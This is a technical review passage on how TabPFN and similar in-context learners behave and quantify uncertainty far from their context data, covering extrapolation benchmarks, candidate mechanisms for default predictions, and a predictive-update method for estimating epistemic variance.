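Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?*. They gave TabPFN-v2 either 11 or 31 equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1, and added noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the targets. They asked for predictions from −4.5 to 4.5, a range whose ends are about seven standard deviations from the mean input. The four functions were a line (y = x), a parabola (y = x²), a step from 0 to 1, and a zigzag of straight pieces. For each function and context size, they generated 100 datasets and measured the average coverage and width of the 95% intervals.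 They compared TabPFN-v2 with Gaussian process regression, choosing the kernel (the function that sets how similar nearby outputs should be) to fit each context.

Inside the range, TabPFN's coverage was between 0.94 and 0.99. The next table gives the results outside it.

| Function | Context rows | TabPFN coverage | TabPFN width | Gaussian process coverage | Gaussian process width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
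| Line | 11 | 0.93 | 5.1 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| Line | 31 | 0.98 | 5.9 | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Parabola | 11 | 0.43 | 8.5 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Parabola | 31 | 0.68 | 11.9 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| Step | 11 | 1.00 | 3.4 | 0.94 | 2.3 |
| Step | 31 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| Zigzag | 11 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Zigzag | 31 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |

TabPFN's mean stayed near the last observed target, while the Gaussian process mean quickly returned to its default, the prior mean of zero.

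TabPFN's behaviour matches none of the three candidates. It did not continue the line or the parabola, and it did not revert to the spread of the context's targets. For the line, those targets average zero and span about 2, but the predictions stayed near −1 on one side of the context's range and near 1 on the other, with intervals more than 5 wide.

A single fixed distribution over the bins does not fit the results well either. Because TabPFN-v2 standardises the targets, such a default should have the same width in every test, measured in standard deviations of the context's targets. With 31 rows, the average widths were about 10 standard deviations for the line, 36 for the parabola and 7.5 for the step. The predictions might still converge further out, but within the range tested they depended heavily on the pattern in the context.

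Zhang and colleagues conclude that TabPFN's uncertainty is markedly better calibrated than the Gaussian process's outside the range. That is fair for this comparison, but the Gaussian process's candidate kernels did not include a linear one, which would have suited the line. The coverage figures are also weaker evidence about TabPFN than they seem, because they depend on how far each function moves outside the range. TabPFN treated the line and the parabola in much the same way, holding its mean and widening its interval. Its intervals were usually wide enough for the line, which rises by 3.5 between x = 1 and x = 4.5, but often too narrow for the parabola, which rises by 19.25. For the step, which is level outside the range, holding the last value happens to be correct.

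High coverage is evidence that a model has learned the rule only if its intervals are also narrow. An interval from −1,000 to 1,000 would have covered practically every label in all four tests without using any data. Anyone who knew the rule would need an interval only 0.39 wide to cover 95 per cent of the noisy labels. With 31 rows from the line, TabPFN's intervals averaged almost exactly that width inside the range, but were 15 times as wide outside it. Its coverage of 0.98 is therefore no evidence that it had learned the slope of the line. The wide intervals are still useful as a warning, and much safer than the Gaussian process's narrow ones around zero.

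Adding rows inside the range made TabPFN less confident outside it. For every function, going from 11 to 31 rows narrowed the model's intervals inside the range and widened them outside.

### Trends in time series

Forecasting requires prediction outside the range of the context, since future times come after the last observed one. Hoo and colleagues represented forecasting problems for TabPFN-v2 as tables with one row per time step. The columns hold a running index, the calendar year, and sine and cosine features that encode the time of day, the season and other cycles. In their synthetic tests, the model predicted 200 steps from a context of the preceding 800.

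The model did not continue linear or exponential trends beyond the observed range. Its forecasts stayed within or close to the range of the targets in the context, consistent with the flat predictions in the previous test. Hoo and colleagues attribute this to pretraining tasks in which the query targets rarely fell outside that range.

However, the model forecast seasonal patterns accurately and with narrow intervals. The running index was just as far out of range in these series, but the sine and cosine features return to values already in the context, so a future January resembles past Januaries in those columns. Whether a query is far from the context therefore depends on which columns matter for the target.

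In another experiment, extra columns contained known influences on the target, such as pulses, ramps and random walks. Most of these columns improved the forecasts substantially, but a column with a linear trend helped little because the targets it implied lay outside the observed range.

Another test used pure noise, for example with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. TabPFN predicted the sample mean, with intervals close to the correct normal ones. This is the right answer for noise, but a model that reverted by default to the spread of the context's targets would give it too, so the test cannot distinguish a default from a learned rule. Classification tests with balanced classes have the same problem.

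### Answers larger than any in the context

The results differ in *TabularMath* (2026), where Cheng, Liu and colleagues turned 114 mathematical problems into programs, 100 from the school-level collection GSM8K and 14 from the AIME competition. Each program produced a table of 2,048 rows whose targets follow exactly from the inputs. In the main test, they sampled 128 rows, sorted them by target, and used the 102 lowest as the context and the 26 highest as the queries. Nearly every correct answer was therefore larger than any target in the context.

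They scored the predictions in two ways. One was the share of answers that were correct after rounding to the nearest whole number. The other was R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ the mean of the query targets. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than the constant ȳ. The two scores can differ greatly. If the targets have a variance of 400 and every prediction is too high by exactly 1, R² is 0.9975 and no answer is correct.

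| GSM8K tasks, 128 rows | Median R², random queries | Median R², highest targets | Exact answers, highest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 0.999 | 0.76 | 7.8% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.989 | −1.34 | 3.8% |
| Largest context target, repeated | – | −1.67 | 3.9% |
| Symbolic regression | – | 1.00 | 76.1% |

TabPFN 2.5 predicted values above the largest observed target and followed the rising answers well enough for a median R² of 0.76, the only positive median among the nine tabular methods in this test. Yet it answered no query exactly in 70 of the 100 GSM8K tasks. The context contained enough information for exact answers in most of those tasks, since symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, got every query right in 72 of the 100 using the same rows.

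The good R² fell to 0.28 with all 2,048 rows, although a model that had found the rule should do at least as well with more examples. On the AIME tasks, TabPFN 2.5's median R² was negative at every context size reported. Cheng and colleagues scored only point predictions, so their results cannot show whether TabPFN's intervals widened where its answers were wrong.

They also tested a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, with the rows written into its prompt. It produced scores for 87 of the GSM8K tasks, answering every query correctly in 32 and none correctly in 49. Its median R² in those 49 failures was −11.1, so its errors were much larger than a cautious default near the observed targets would usually produce. Some caution is due because the scoring counted a reply of "unknown" as a prediction of zero.

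### Why the tests disagree

| Test | TabPFN version | Inputs of the queries | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | v2 | outside the range | near the last observed target |
| Hoo and colleagues | v2 | time index outside, cyclic features inside | within or near the observed targets |
| Cheng and colleagues | v2 and 2.5 | mostly inside the range | v2 poor, 2.5 follows the larger targets |

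Part of the disagreement comes from the model version. *TabularMath* gave both versions the same tables, and the older one did only slightly better than repeating the largest context target. This fits the other two tests, which both used v2. The newer version's R² shows that PFNs do not inevitably make flat predictions.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of function. TabPFN 2.5 gave exact answers to 33.5 per cent of the high-target queries on linear tasks, but only 6.5 per cent on quadratic tasks and 0.3 per cent on purely multiplicative ones. In the curves from v2, a flat prediction was right for the step function but badly wrong for the parabola.

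The largest difference in design is in the inputs. In *TabularMath*, 82 per cent of the high-target GSM8K queries had every original numerical input within its observed range. Suppose a target is price times quantity, and the context includes prices up to 10 and quantities up to 10 but never high values of both together. A query with 9 of each has a target of 81, which may exceed every target in the context even though both inputs are within range. This is a milder test of extrapolation than predicting at x = 4.5 from inputs that end at 1. Cheng and colleagues report separate results for queries inside and outside the input range only for the formula-fitting methods and simple baselines, not for TabPFN. The R² of 0.76 is therefore compatible with Fortini and colleagues' finding that the same version of TabPFN becomes uncertain about classes away from its context.

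The evidence on numerical predictions does not support a general return to maximum entropy. TabPFN-v2 tends to hold its mean near the observed targets and widen its interval, and TabPFN 2.5 can predict beyond those targets when most inputs remain familiar. A stricter test is needed to show what TabPFN 2.5 does when the inputs are far from the observed data. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) has a suitable design. It stretches the range of every input around its centre and keeps only queries with at least one input outside its observed range. Recording the mean and interval at each stretch would show whether TabPFN 2.5's predictions continue the rule, level off, or merely have intervals so wide that they would contain almost any true value.

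## Why predictions fall back to a default far from the data

Fortini and colleagues observed near-uniform class probabilities far from the moons and spirals, and there are at least four possible explanations. These probabilities may be the correct Bayesian answer under the pretraining prior. Pretraining may have included too few distant queries for the network to learn how to handle them. Attention, which compares a query with the context rows in a transformer, may weight all rows about equally when they are all far from the query. Or constants inside the network may dominate the output when the input is unfamiliar. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different results for the imbalanced test, in which 24 context rows belong to one class and 6 to the other.

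### Returning to the prior

A Bayesian predictor falls back on its prior wherever the context carries no information about the query. Whether this happens for every query far from the data depends on how the prior relates distant points to each other.

In a Gaussian process, the correlation between the function's values at two inputs usually falls as the distance d between the inputs grows. A common choice for this correlation is exp(−d²/2), with a length scale of 1. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and the context is a single noiseless observation of 1. At distance d from that observation, the posterior mean is exp(−d²/2) and the posterior variance is 1 − exp(−d²).

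This becomes a classifier if the probability of class A is Φ(f), where f is the function's value and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Averaging Φ(f) over the posterior gives class A a probability of Φ(m/√(1 + v)), where m and v are the posterior mean and variance of f.

| Distance from the observation | Mean | Variance | Probability of class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
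| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

By distance 3, the observation has almost no influence. The class probability ends at 0.5 because the prior makes every function f as likely as −f, which swaps the two classes. With K interchangeable classes, the same symmetry gives each class a probability of 1/K.

Far from the observation, f follows a standard normal distribution, so Φ(f) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. This is the same distribution as the bias of the earlier Beta(1,1) coin, so most of the uncertainty is aleatoric. A larger prior variance would push Φ(f) towards 0 and 1 and make more of the uncertainty epistemic, but the prediction would stay at 0.5.

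In the imbalanced test, this prior gives 0.5/0.5 far from the data, whatever the context contains. A more realistic prior would also treat the overall class balance as unknown, so the context would affect predictions for far queries. If the 30 labels were independent given the balance, the coin-flip formula would again give 0.78 for the majority class. But under a prior in which neighbours tend to share a label, the labels are not independent, and 24 rows from one cluster provide much less evidence about the balance than 24 separate flips. In the extreme case where each cluster has a single label, the context amounts to one flip of each kind, and the formula gives 2/4. An exact Bayesian predictor could therefore give the majority class anywhere from 0.5 to 0.78, depending on how its prior produces imbalance.

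A prior over straight lines behaves differently because the data affect predictions at any distance. Suppose the log-odds of class A at input x are wx, and the posterior for the slope w is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. As x grows, the probability of class A tends to 1 for any positive slope and to 0 for any negative slope. The average over slopes therefore tends to the posterior probability that w is positive, which is Φ(0.5/√0.5) = 0.76. As x goes to −∞, the average tends to 0.24.

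As x grows, the total entropy approaches 0.55 nats. Almost all of it is epistemic because each slope alone gives a nearly certain prediction. At x = 100, only about 0.014 nats are aleatoric. Ordinary logistic regression with a fitted slope of 0.5 would give a probability approaching 1, because it uses only the fitted slope and doesn't account for the possibility that the slope is negative.

In an 80/20 context, the predicted probability of the same class is 0.76 far from the data in one direction and 0.24 in the opposite direction, so the predictions don't simply follow the context frequencies. A sweep in only the first direction could miss this, because 0.76 is close to 0.80.

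TabPFN uses a different prior, in which the links in causal graphs are neural networks or decision trees (as Zhang and colleagues describe). A decision tree is constant beyond its last split, so a prior with many trees would favour holding the last observed value. TabPFN-v2 did roughly this in Zhang and colleagues' numerical tests. In *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) compare two versions of a tree on one upward-sloping dataset. Outside the training range, the version with constant leaves levelled off, while the version with a Gaussian process in each leaf continued the trend with widening intervals. They fitted the prior mean of each process to the data, and a Gaussian process returns to a constant only if its prior mean is constant.

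It is an open question whether 0.5/0.5 is the right Bayesian answer for TabPFN's prior, because nobody can currently compute the exact posterior predictive distribution for a prior this complex (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*).

### Far queries are rare in pretraining

Even if the prior gives a definite answer for queries far from the data, the network may not have learned it. Pretraining picks the queries at random from the rows of each synthetic dataset, as *TabCUQ* (2026) describes, so they come from the same distribution as the context.

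Queries can still fall slightly outside the context's range. With 30 context rows and one query, each of the 31 rows is equally likely to have the highest value of a given continuous feature, and likewise the lowest, so the query falls outside the context's range on that feature with probability 2/31, or 6.5 per cent. With ten independent features, the chance that at least one is out of range is about 49 per cent.

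Pretraining does almost nothing to improve predictions on queries far from the data, because such queries are rare. If a feature is normally distributed, only about one query in 1.7 million lies more than five standard deviations from the mean. Even if the network's log loss on those queries were 10 nats worse than the best possible, which is a large error, its average loss would rise by only about 0.000006 nats. The real figure is less extreme, because current priors include non-normal features, and heavy-tailed features make far queries more common. The argument is also weaker for TabPFN-3, because Prior Labs added out-of-distribution tasks to its pretraining.

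Hülskamp and colleagues provide some evidence that rarity in pretraining matters. They trained TabICL networks on synthetic tables whose labels came from a small neural network with random weights. Because they knew this labelling prior, they could approximate the exact Bayesian prediction with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the posterior. The trained networks came very close to this reference. The remaining deviations appeared at context sizes that were rare in pretraining. These were small contexts when sizes were distributed uniformly and large contexts when they were distributed log-uniformly.

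The experiment varied the size of the context, not the query's distance from the data, so it supports the pretraining explanation only by analogy. Hülskamp and colleagues argue that for inputs that never occur in pretraining, the training objective places no constraint on the network and the architecture determines the output.

This explanation is incomplete because it covers why a network might depart from the Bayesian answer but not what the network outputs instead, so it gives no particular value for the imbalanced test. It does imply that networks differing only in their random starting weights and synthetic data may make different predictions for queries far from the data, since nothing in training forced their predictions to match there.

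In Hülskamp and colleagues' experiments with small TabICL networks, pairs of independently trained networks chose different top classes for 9.1 per cent of test rows from real tables after about 10,000 pretraining datasets. More pretraining data reduced this only to 7.6 per cent. Disagreement was also higher on datasets outside the prior's support. Nobody has yet reported how disagreement changes with distance from the context. If several independently trained networks all predicted 0.5/0.5 at 64 standard deviations, the cause would more likely be the prior or something in their shared architecture than chance.

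### Attention over distant rows

When a transformer processes a query, attention computes a score for each context row. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network uses them to average information from the rows. If the weights applied directly to the labels, the probability of a class would be the total weight of the context rows with that label.

McCarter tried to find a scoring rule of this kind that reproduces the curves of TabPFN's first version, with one example at −1 and one at +1. No simple rule matched exactly. The best approximation gave row i, at distance dᵢ from the query, the weight

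wᵢ = exp(1/√dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(1/√dⱼ)

As a query moves away from the context examples, all the scores approach zero, so the weights become equal and each class's probability approaches its share of the context rows. For a query at 0.9, the scores are 3.16 for the example at +1 and 0.73 for the one at −1, so the class at +1 gets a probability of 0.92. For a query at 3, the scores are 0.71 and 0.50, and the probability falls to 0.55. At 10, it is 0.51. In the imbalanced test, the two class probabilities approach 0.8 and 0.2.

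This fallback depends on the scores becoming alike, so it isn't inherent in attention. Two other distance-based scoring rules give quite different results for the same pair of examples.

| Score for a row at distance d | Query at 0.9 | Query at 3 | Query at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√d | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| −d | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| −d²/2 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the score is −d, the difference between the two examples' scores stays at 2 however far the query moves, so the prediction levels off at 0.88. If the score is −d²/2, the difference keeps growing and the nearer example's weight approaches 1. Both rules give nearer examples more weight, but neither returns the prediction to the context frequencies.

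The evidence for the inverse-square-root rule is also weak. McCarter fitted the rule to the network's outputs without examining its attention weights, and the fit was best between the two examples rather than outside them, where the fallback would occur.

His other experiments contradict the formula, so it is best read as a rough description of one curve. With four copies of the red example at −1 and a single green one at +1, the formula lowers the probability of green at x = 3 from 0.55 to 0.24, but TabPFN's probability of green rose on that side when he repeated the red example. Putting the feature in sixteen identical columns multiplies every distance by four and halves every score, which should move the prediction at 0.9 from 0.92 to 0.77. But in TabPFN, copying the feature pushed predictions away from 0.5.

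Numerical predictions from later versions are also hard to reconcile with evenly spread weights. In one test, TabPFN-v2 was given 11 points from the line y = x between −1 and 1. For a query at 4.5, the inverse-square-root weights are almost equal and the weighted average of the targets is about 0.02, but TabPFN-v2 predicted a value near 1. A weighted average of the context's targets also cannot exceed the largest of them, yet TabPFN 2.5's predictions did in tests by Cheng and colleagues. Tree ensembles, which have this limit, were correct on at most 0.2 per cent of the same queries. These versions of TabPFN therefore compute more than an average of the context's labels when they predict numerical targets.

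For classification, the explanation may fit TabPFN-3 better than the versions people have studied, because its class probabilities are a weighted average of the context labels. To reach 0.5/0.5 in the imbalanced test, the network would have to give each minority row four times the weight of a majority row. But the weights depend on features that many earlier layers have transformed, so the weights may still differ between rows when the query is far away.

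### Constants inside the network

Most layers of a neural network multiply their input by a matrix of weights and add a bias, a vector that doesn't depend on the input. If the product becomes very small, the biases determine the output. For example, a final layer with biases of 1.39 and 0 for two classes outputs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when its input is zero.

Kang and colleagues proposed this to explain why the ordinary networks in their experiments reverted to the best constant prediction. This happened in both convolutional networks and transformers, on data that included Amazon reviews and photographs of household goods, skin lesions and faces. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. They used the classifier's average confidence as the score, which ranged from 0.5 for indistinguishable sets to 1.

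In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, Kang and colleagues found that rotating the images or adding noise shrank the product of weights and features, especially in the later layers. They suggest that training examples produce features in a few directions, that the weight matrices respond mainly to those directions, and that features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside them and so weaken at each layer. They also computed the network's output with no signal at one of its last layers and found that it was close to the best constant prediction.

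In networks that predict a mean and a variance, the predicted variance increased on unfamiliar inputs, towards the best value to predict without seeing the input. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs just produce small outputs, which a softmax turns into similar probabilities.

Some unfamiliar inputs move predictions away from the constant, and the internal measurements fit these exceptions too. The altered digits that had this effect had larger features than ordinary digits. In a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces, blurring led to reversion, while speckled noise enlarged the features and moved predictions further from the constant. The network gave speckled faces higher ages, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can exaggerate a feature the network relies on. A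 pump at 140 °C might be a tabular example, if the network has learned to associate heat with failure.

An ordinary classifier learns its biases from the user's dataset, so they can encode an 80/20 class split. An in-context learner's biases come from pretraining, and the user's context can't change them. If the classes are interchangeable across the pretraining tasks, the best constant prediction gives them equal probabilities. In the imbalanced test, the model would then predict 0.5/0.5 far from the data.

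The signal from the query could also fade while the signal from the context survives. The network would still have a summary of the context labels and would probably output something close to 0.8/0.2. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on where in the network the signal fades.

### Defaults learned from hard examples

A follow-up on language models suggests that the default need not be an average over all the training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. They called a question unfamiliar if the model did poorly on it before fine-tuning, even with a few worked examples in the prompt.

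In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, this was true only of the familiar questions, while half of the unfamiliar ones had the answer B and half had C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model approached equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second approached 50 per cent B and 50 per cent C. The two datasets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have set the default.

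The same happened with short factual questions. Fine-tuning the model to answer "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions made it give that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were randomly assigned to questions, how often the model gave that answer didn't vary with familiarity.

The proposed explanation for the fallback is that a model unable to learn the individual answers to hard questions can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. This reasoning extends to PFNs, though nobody has tested it there. In many pretraining tasks, some queries must have features that barely help predict the label. The network's best prediction for these queries is the class balance, which it can estimate from the context. A default learned this way would be close to 0.8/0.2 in the imbalanced test. The network would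 apply this default to queries far from the data only if it represents them like the uninformative ones.

### Networks that become more confident

By contrast, an older paper, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), showed that a large class of networks almost always makes high-confidence predictions far from its training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into regions and applies a single linear formula in each.

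A query that moves outward in a straight line eventually enters a region that never ends, where the log-odds change linearly. If they are 2x − 1, for instance, the probability is 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.9999 at x = 5. The prediction can level off short of certainty only if the log-odds happen to have no slope in that direction. In practice, the range of possible inputs limits this growth, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, unlike most columns in a table, although TabPFN-3.5 clips its standardised inputs at 100.

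Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, try to reconcile this divergence with the reversion to a constant. They argue that divergence occurs in networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalisation layers. By contrast, they argue, softmax outputs can't diverge, normalisation keeps features bounded, and in high dimensions the output for an unfamiliar input depends on little more than the biases.

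In their own experiments, they trained small networks on y = x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the predictions of a network of GELU units (a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers) kept growing, but only linearly. They reached about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The training targets ranged from 0 to 9 and would average 3 for evenly spread inputs, so these plateaus were far from the best constant prediction. Bounded features can therefore make a prediction level off without making it revert to a sensible default.

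The argument about softmax doesn't settle the conflict for classifiers, because probabilities can't exceed 1 but can approach it, as Hein and colleagues found. A better explanation is that the two groups studied different kinds of unfamiliar input, so both findings can hold for the same network. Hein and colleagues considered inputs that move outward without limit. Most of the unfamiliar inputs that Kang and colleagues used were corrupted images, sketches or photographs in a different style, whose pixel values stay within the usual range.

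A tabular sweep is more like the outward movement, since the feature values themselves keep growing. But TabPFN is a transformer, and transformers normally include layer normalisation, which rescales each vector of features to a standard size. Making a vector a thousand times longer without changing its direction leaves its normalised form the same. The output should therefore level off far from the context, but the level could differ between directions. Such a plateau would not be a default under the sweep test, which requires convergence to the same prediction in every direction.

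### Evidence from in-context learners

| Explanation | Far prediction for the 80/20 context | Tests on in-context learners |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, only nearby points linked | 0.5/0.5, or up to 0.78/0.22 if the class balance is unknown | close match to Bayesian references on typical inputs, none on far queries |
| Exact inference, straight lines | depends on direction | as above |
| Far queries rare in pretraining | no fixed value, and networks may disagree | larger errors on rare context sizes, distance not varied |
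| Evenly spread attention | 0.8/0.2 | fit to one TabPFN-v1 curve, at odds with other results |
| Constants in the network | 0.5/0.5, or 0.8/0.2 if the context's labels still have an effect | none |

Network constants are the mechanism with the most detailed internal evidence, but nobody has tested them on an in-context learner. If the test with imbalanced classes were run and predictions stayed at 0.5/0.5, that would count against evenly spread attention and defaults based on the class balance. Two candidates would remain: a prior that links only nearby points, and constants that encode equal probabilities.

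Changing the prior would distinguish these two. One could train two small PFNs with the same architecture, one on functions from a Gaussian process and the other on straight lines, with far queries included in the pretraining of both. If the networks have learned Bayesian prediction, the first should return to 0.5 and the second should level off at values that differ by direction. Both can be compared with computed answers. Repeating the sweep after pretraining without far queries would then show how much the behaviour depends on training on them.

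With access to an existing model's weights, one can check more directly by recording the size of the query's features at each layer and the attention weight on each context row along a sweep. Evenly spread attention would give nearly equal attention weights. If constants are responsible, the query's features should shrink relative to the biases, and replacing those features with zeros should barely change the far prediction.

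## Splitting uncertainty by watching predictions change as examples are added

Whatever the reason TabPFN outputs 0.5 for a query far from its data, users need to know how much of that uncertainty more data could remove. They can't learn this from a single prediction, but they can learn from how predictions change. Seeing one head distinguished the three coins because it moved the prediction for each by a different amount. Fortini and colleagues measure how far the prediction for a query moves as each context row is added, and estimate the epistemic uncertainty from the size of these movements. Their method needs only the model's outputs, not its weights or pretraining data.

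### From predictive updates to a variance

For a two-class context of n rows, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the rows.
2. For every k from 1 to n, give the model the first k rows as its context and record gₖ, its probability of class 1 for the query.
3. Compute the predictive updates, Dₖ = gₖ − gₖ₋₁.
4. Estimate the epistemic variance as

(1/n²) Σ k² Dₖ²

We can check the formula on a coin of unknown bias, where the exact Bayesian answer is known. The predicted probability of heads starts at 0.5 and, after h heads in t flips, is (h + 1)/(t + 2).

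| Flip k | Result | Prediction gₖ | Update Dₖ | k²Dₖ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 0.667 | +0.167 | 0.028 |
| 2 | tails | 0.500 | −0.167 | 0.111 |
| 3 | heads | 0.600 | +0.100 | 0.090 |
| 4 | heads | 0.667 | +0.067 | 0.071 |
| 5 | tails | 0.571 | −0.095 | 0.227 |

The last column adds up to 0.527, and dividing by 5² gives a variance estimate of 0.021. The exact posterior for the bias is Beta(4,3), which has a variance of 0.031, so the estimate is about a third too low after five flips. After 200 flips, the estimate and the exact variance usually agree to within about 10 per cent.

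For numerical labels, Fortini and colleagues pick a threshold t and track the probability that the label is at most t. The formula then gives the epistemic variance of that probability, which can vary with t.

### Why past updates can stand in for future ones

If rows like those in the context kept arriving forever and the prediction for the query eventually settled, its final value would equal gₙ plus the sum of all future updates, Dₙ₊₁ + Dₙ₊₂ + …. The variance of that final value given the present context is the epistemic variance that the method tries to estimate.

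For an exact Bayesian predictor, each future update averages zero given everything before it. The updates are then uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their expected squares. Updates also tend to shrink as the context grows, because each new row is a smaller share of the evidence. If they shrink in proportion to 1/k, then k²Dₖ² fluctuates around some constant V, and the future squares add up to roughly

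V/(n+1)² + V/(n+2)² + … ≈ V/n

The future updates are unavailable, but the average of k²Dₖ² over the rows already seen estimates V. Dividing that average by n gives the formula in step 4.

The predictive central limit theorem implies that, under certain conditions, the final value given the context is approximately normal with mean gₙ and variance V/n when n is large. A 95% band for the final value is therefore gₙ ± 1.96√(V/n). This is called a credible band because it is derived from a posterior distribution.

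The theorem describes where the model's predictions would end up, which may differ from the truth. In a related setting, *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* (2024) argues that predictive limits help mainly with computation, and that a result about the posterior under a fixed true distribution matters more for statistics.

### The conditions and the assumed rate

The theorem's main conditions concern the drift, the average update that the model's own predictions imply for the next row. An exact Bayesian predictor has no drift. Fortini and colleagues allow some, provided that the total remaining drift shrinks faster than the random part of the updates. An earlier version of their work required the drifts' absolute sizes to have a finite weighted sum. The current version's requirement is weaker because it adds the drifts with their signs, so upward and downward drifts can cancel.

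Another condition sets the rate γ. The sum of squared future updates, multiplied by n^γ, must converge to a positive number. If the updates are proportional to 1/k, γ is 1 and the bands narrow in proportion to 1/√n. Fortini and colleagues cannot reliably estimate γ for TabPFN and assume it is 1.

A wrong rate would change the width of the bands but not the normal shape. Suppose the squared updates really shrink like 1/k^1.5 (γ = 0.5). The future squared updates then add up to about 2/√n times a constant, but the formula gives 0.67/√n times the same constant. The estimated variance would be a third of the true one, and the bands would be too narrow by a factor of 1.7.

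Fortini and colleagues checked the conditions on two small transformers with the same architecture, one trained for 600 steps and the other for 50,000. Both were trained only on coin flips, with every bias equally likely. Each then generated 16 sequences of about 10,000 flips from its own predictions. Because a flip has only two outcomes, the drift can be calculated without simulation. If the current prediction is 0.6, and would become 0.61 after heads and 0.585 after tails, the drift is 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.585 − 0.6 = 0.

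On both networks the results were consistent with the conditions at γ = 1, although the drift was not negligible on the less trained one, the 600-step network. At flip 2,000, the square of that network's remaining drift was 0.64 times the sum of its squared future updates, compared with 0.005 for the other network. Its updates were also too small for coins with a strong bias. Its estimates of V for those coins were only 0.3 to 0.5 times the correct value, so the method would have understated its epistemic uncertainty.

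None of this shows that TabPFN meets the conditions. Fortini and colleagues tried to test the older, stronger conditions on it, but simulation noise obscured the signal, and they did not test the new ones. Coin flips also have no inputs, so even a perfect result on these transformers would not show how updates behave at a query far from the context.

In practice, a model may not need to satisfy the martingale property exactly. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) found signs that TabPFN violates both this property and a looser alternative. Even so, simulating new rows from TabPFN's own predictions gave intervals with close to the intended coverage.

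### Shuffles, single-class prefixes and cost

The order of the rows doesn't affect TabPFN's final prediction, but it does affect how the prediction changes as rows are added. If all the rows of one class came first, the early updates would be misleadingly small. This is why the rows are shuffled, although a different shuffle gives a somewhat different variance.

The first few rows often belong to a single class. Fortini and colleagues then set gₖ to 1 if the first k rows are all in class 1, and to 0 if none are, instead of using TabPFN's output. When the numerical labels so far have fewer than two distinct values, they use the distribution of those labels. TabPFN can't predict from an empty context, so the sum starts at k = 2.

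This substitution can add a large update when the classes are unbalanced. With 24 rows of one class and 6 of the other, about 30 per cent of shuffles begin with at least five rows of the majority class. Suppose the first minority row comes sixth and the prediction for a far query drops from 1 to 0.5. That update alone adds 36 × 0.25 / 30² = 0.01 to the variance, even if TabPFN's own prediction would have been 0.5 throughout. Averaging over several shuffles would reduce the effect of an unlucky order but take several times as much computation.

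The compute for one TabPFN run grows with the square of the number of rows, so the total for runs on 1, 2, …, n rows grows as about n³/3. For 1,000 rows, the total is about 333 times the compute of one prediction from the full context. Extra queries add little because each run can handle all of them at once. Fortini and colleagues call the total modest for the small and medium tables that TabPFN typically handles, though their coverage experiment took about 700 hours of GPU time.

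### From variance to entropy

The variance has to become an entropy before it can split the total uncertainty in nats. A normal distribution is unsuitable for this because it can extend below 0 or above 1, where no probability can lie. Fortini and colleagues replace it with the Beta distribution that has the same mean g and variance s². Its parameters are

α = gT and β = (1 − g)T, where T = g(1 − g)/s² − 1

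The aleatoric uncertainty is then the average entropy of a label whose probability follows this distribution:

ψ(α + β + 1) − g ψ(α + 1) − (1 − g) ψ(β + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The epistemic uncertainty is the rest of the total entropy.

A prediction of 0.5 with a variance of 0.01 gives T = 0.25/0.01 − 1 = 24, and hence Beta(12,12). The aleatoric term is ψ(25) − ψ(13), which for whole numbers is 1/13 + 1/14 + … + 1/24 = 0.673 nats. The total entropy is 0.693 nats, so 0.020 nats are epistemic. That is only 3 per cent of the total, even though the standard deviation is 0.1 and the final probability could easily turn out to be 0.4 or 0.6. A variance of 1/12 gives Beta(1,1) and reproduces the 0.193 nats of the coin with unknown bias.

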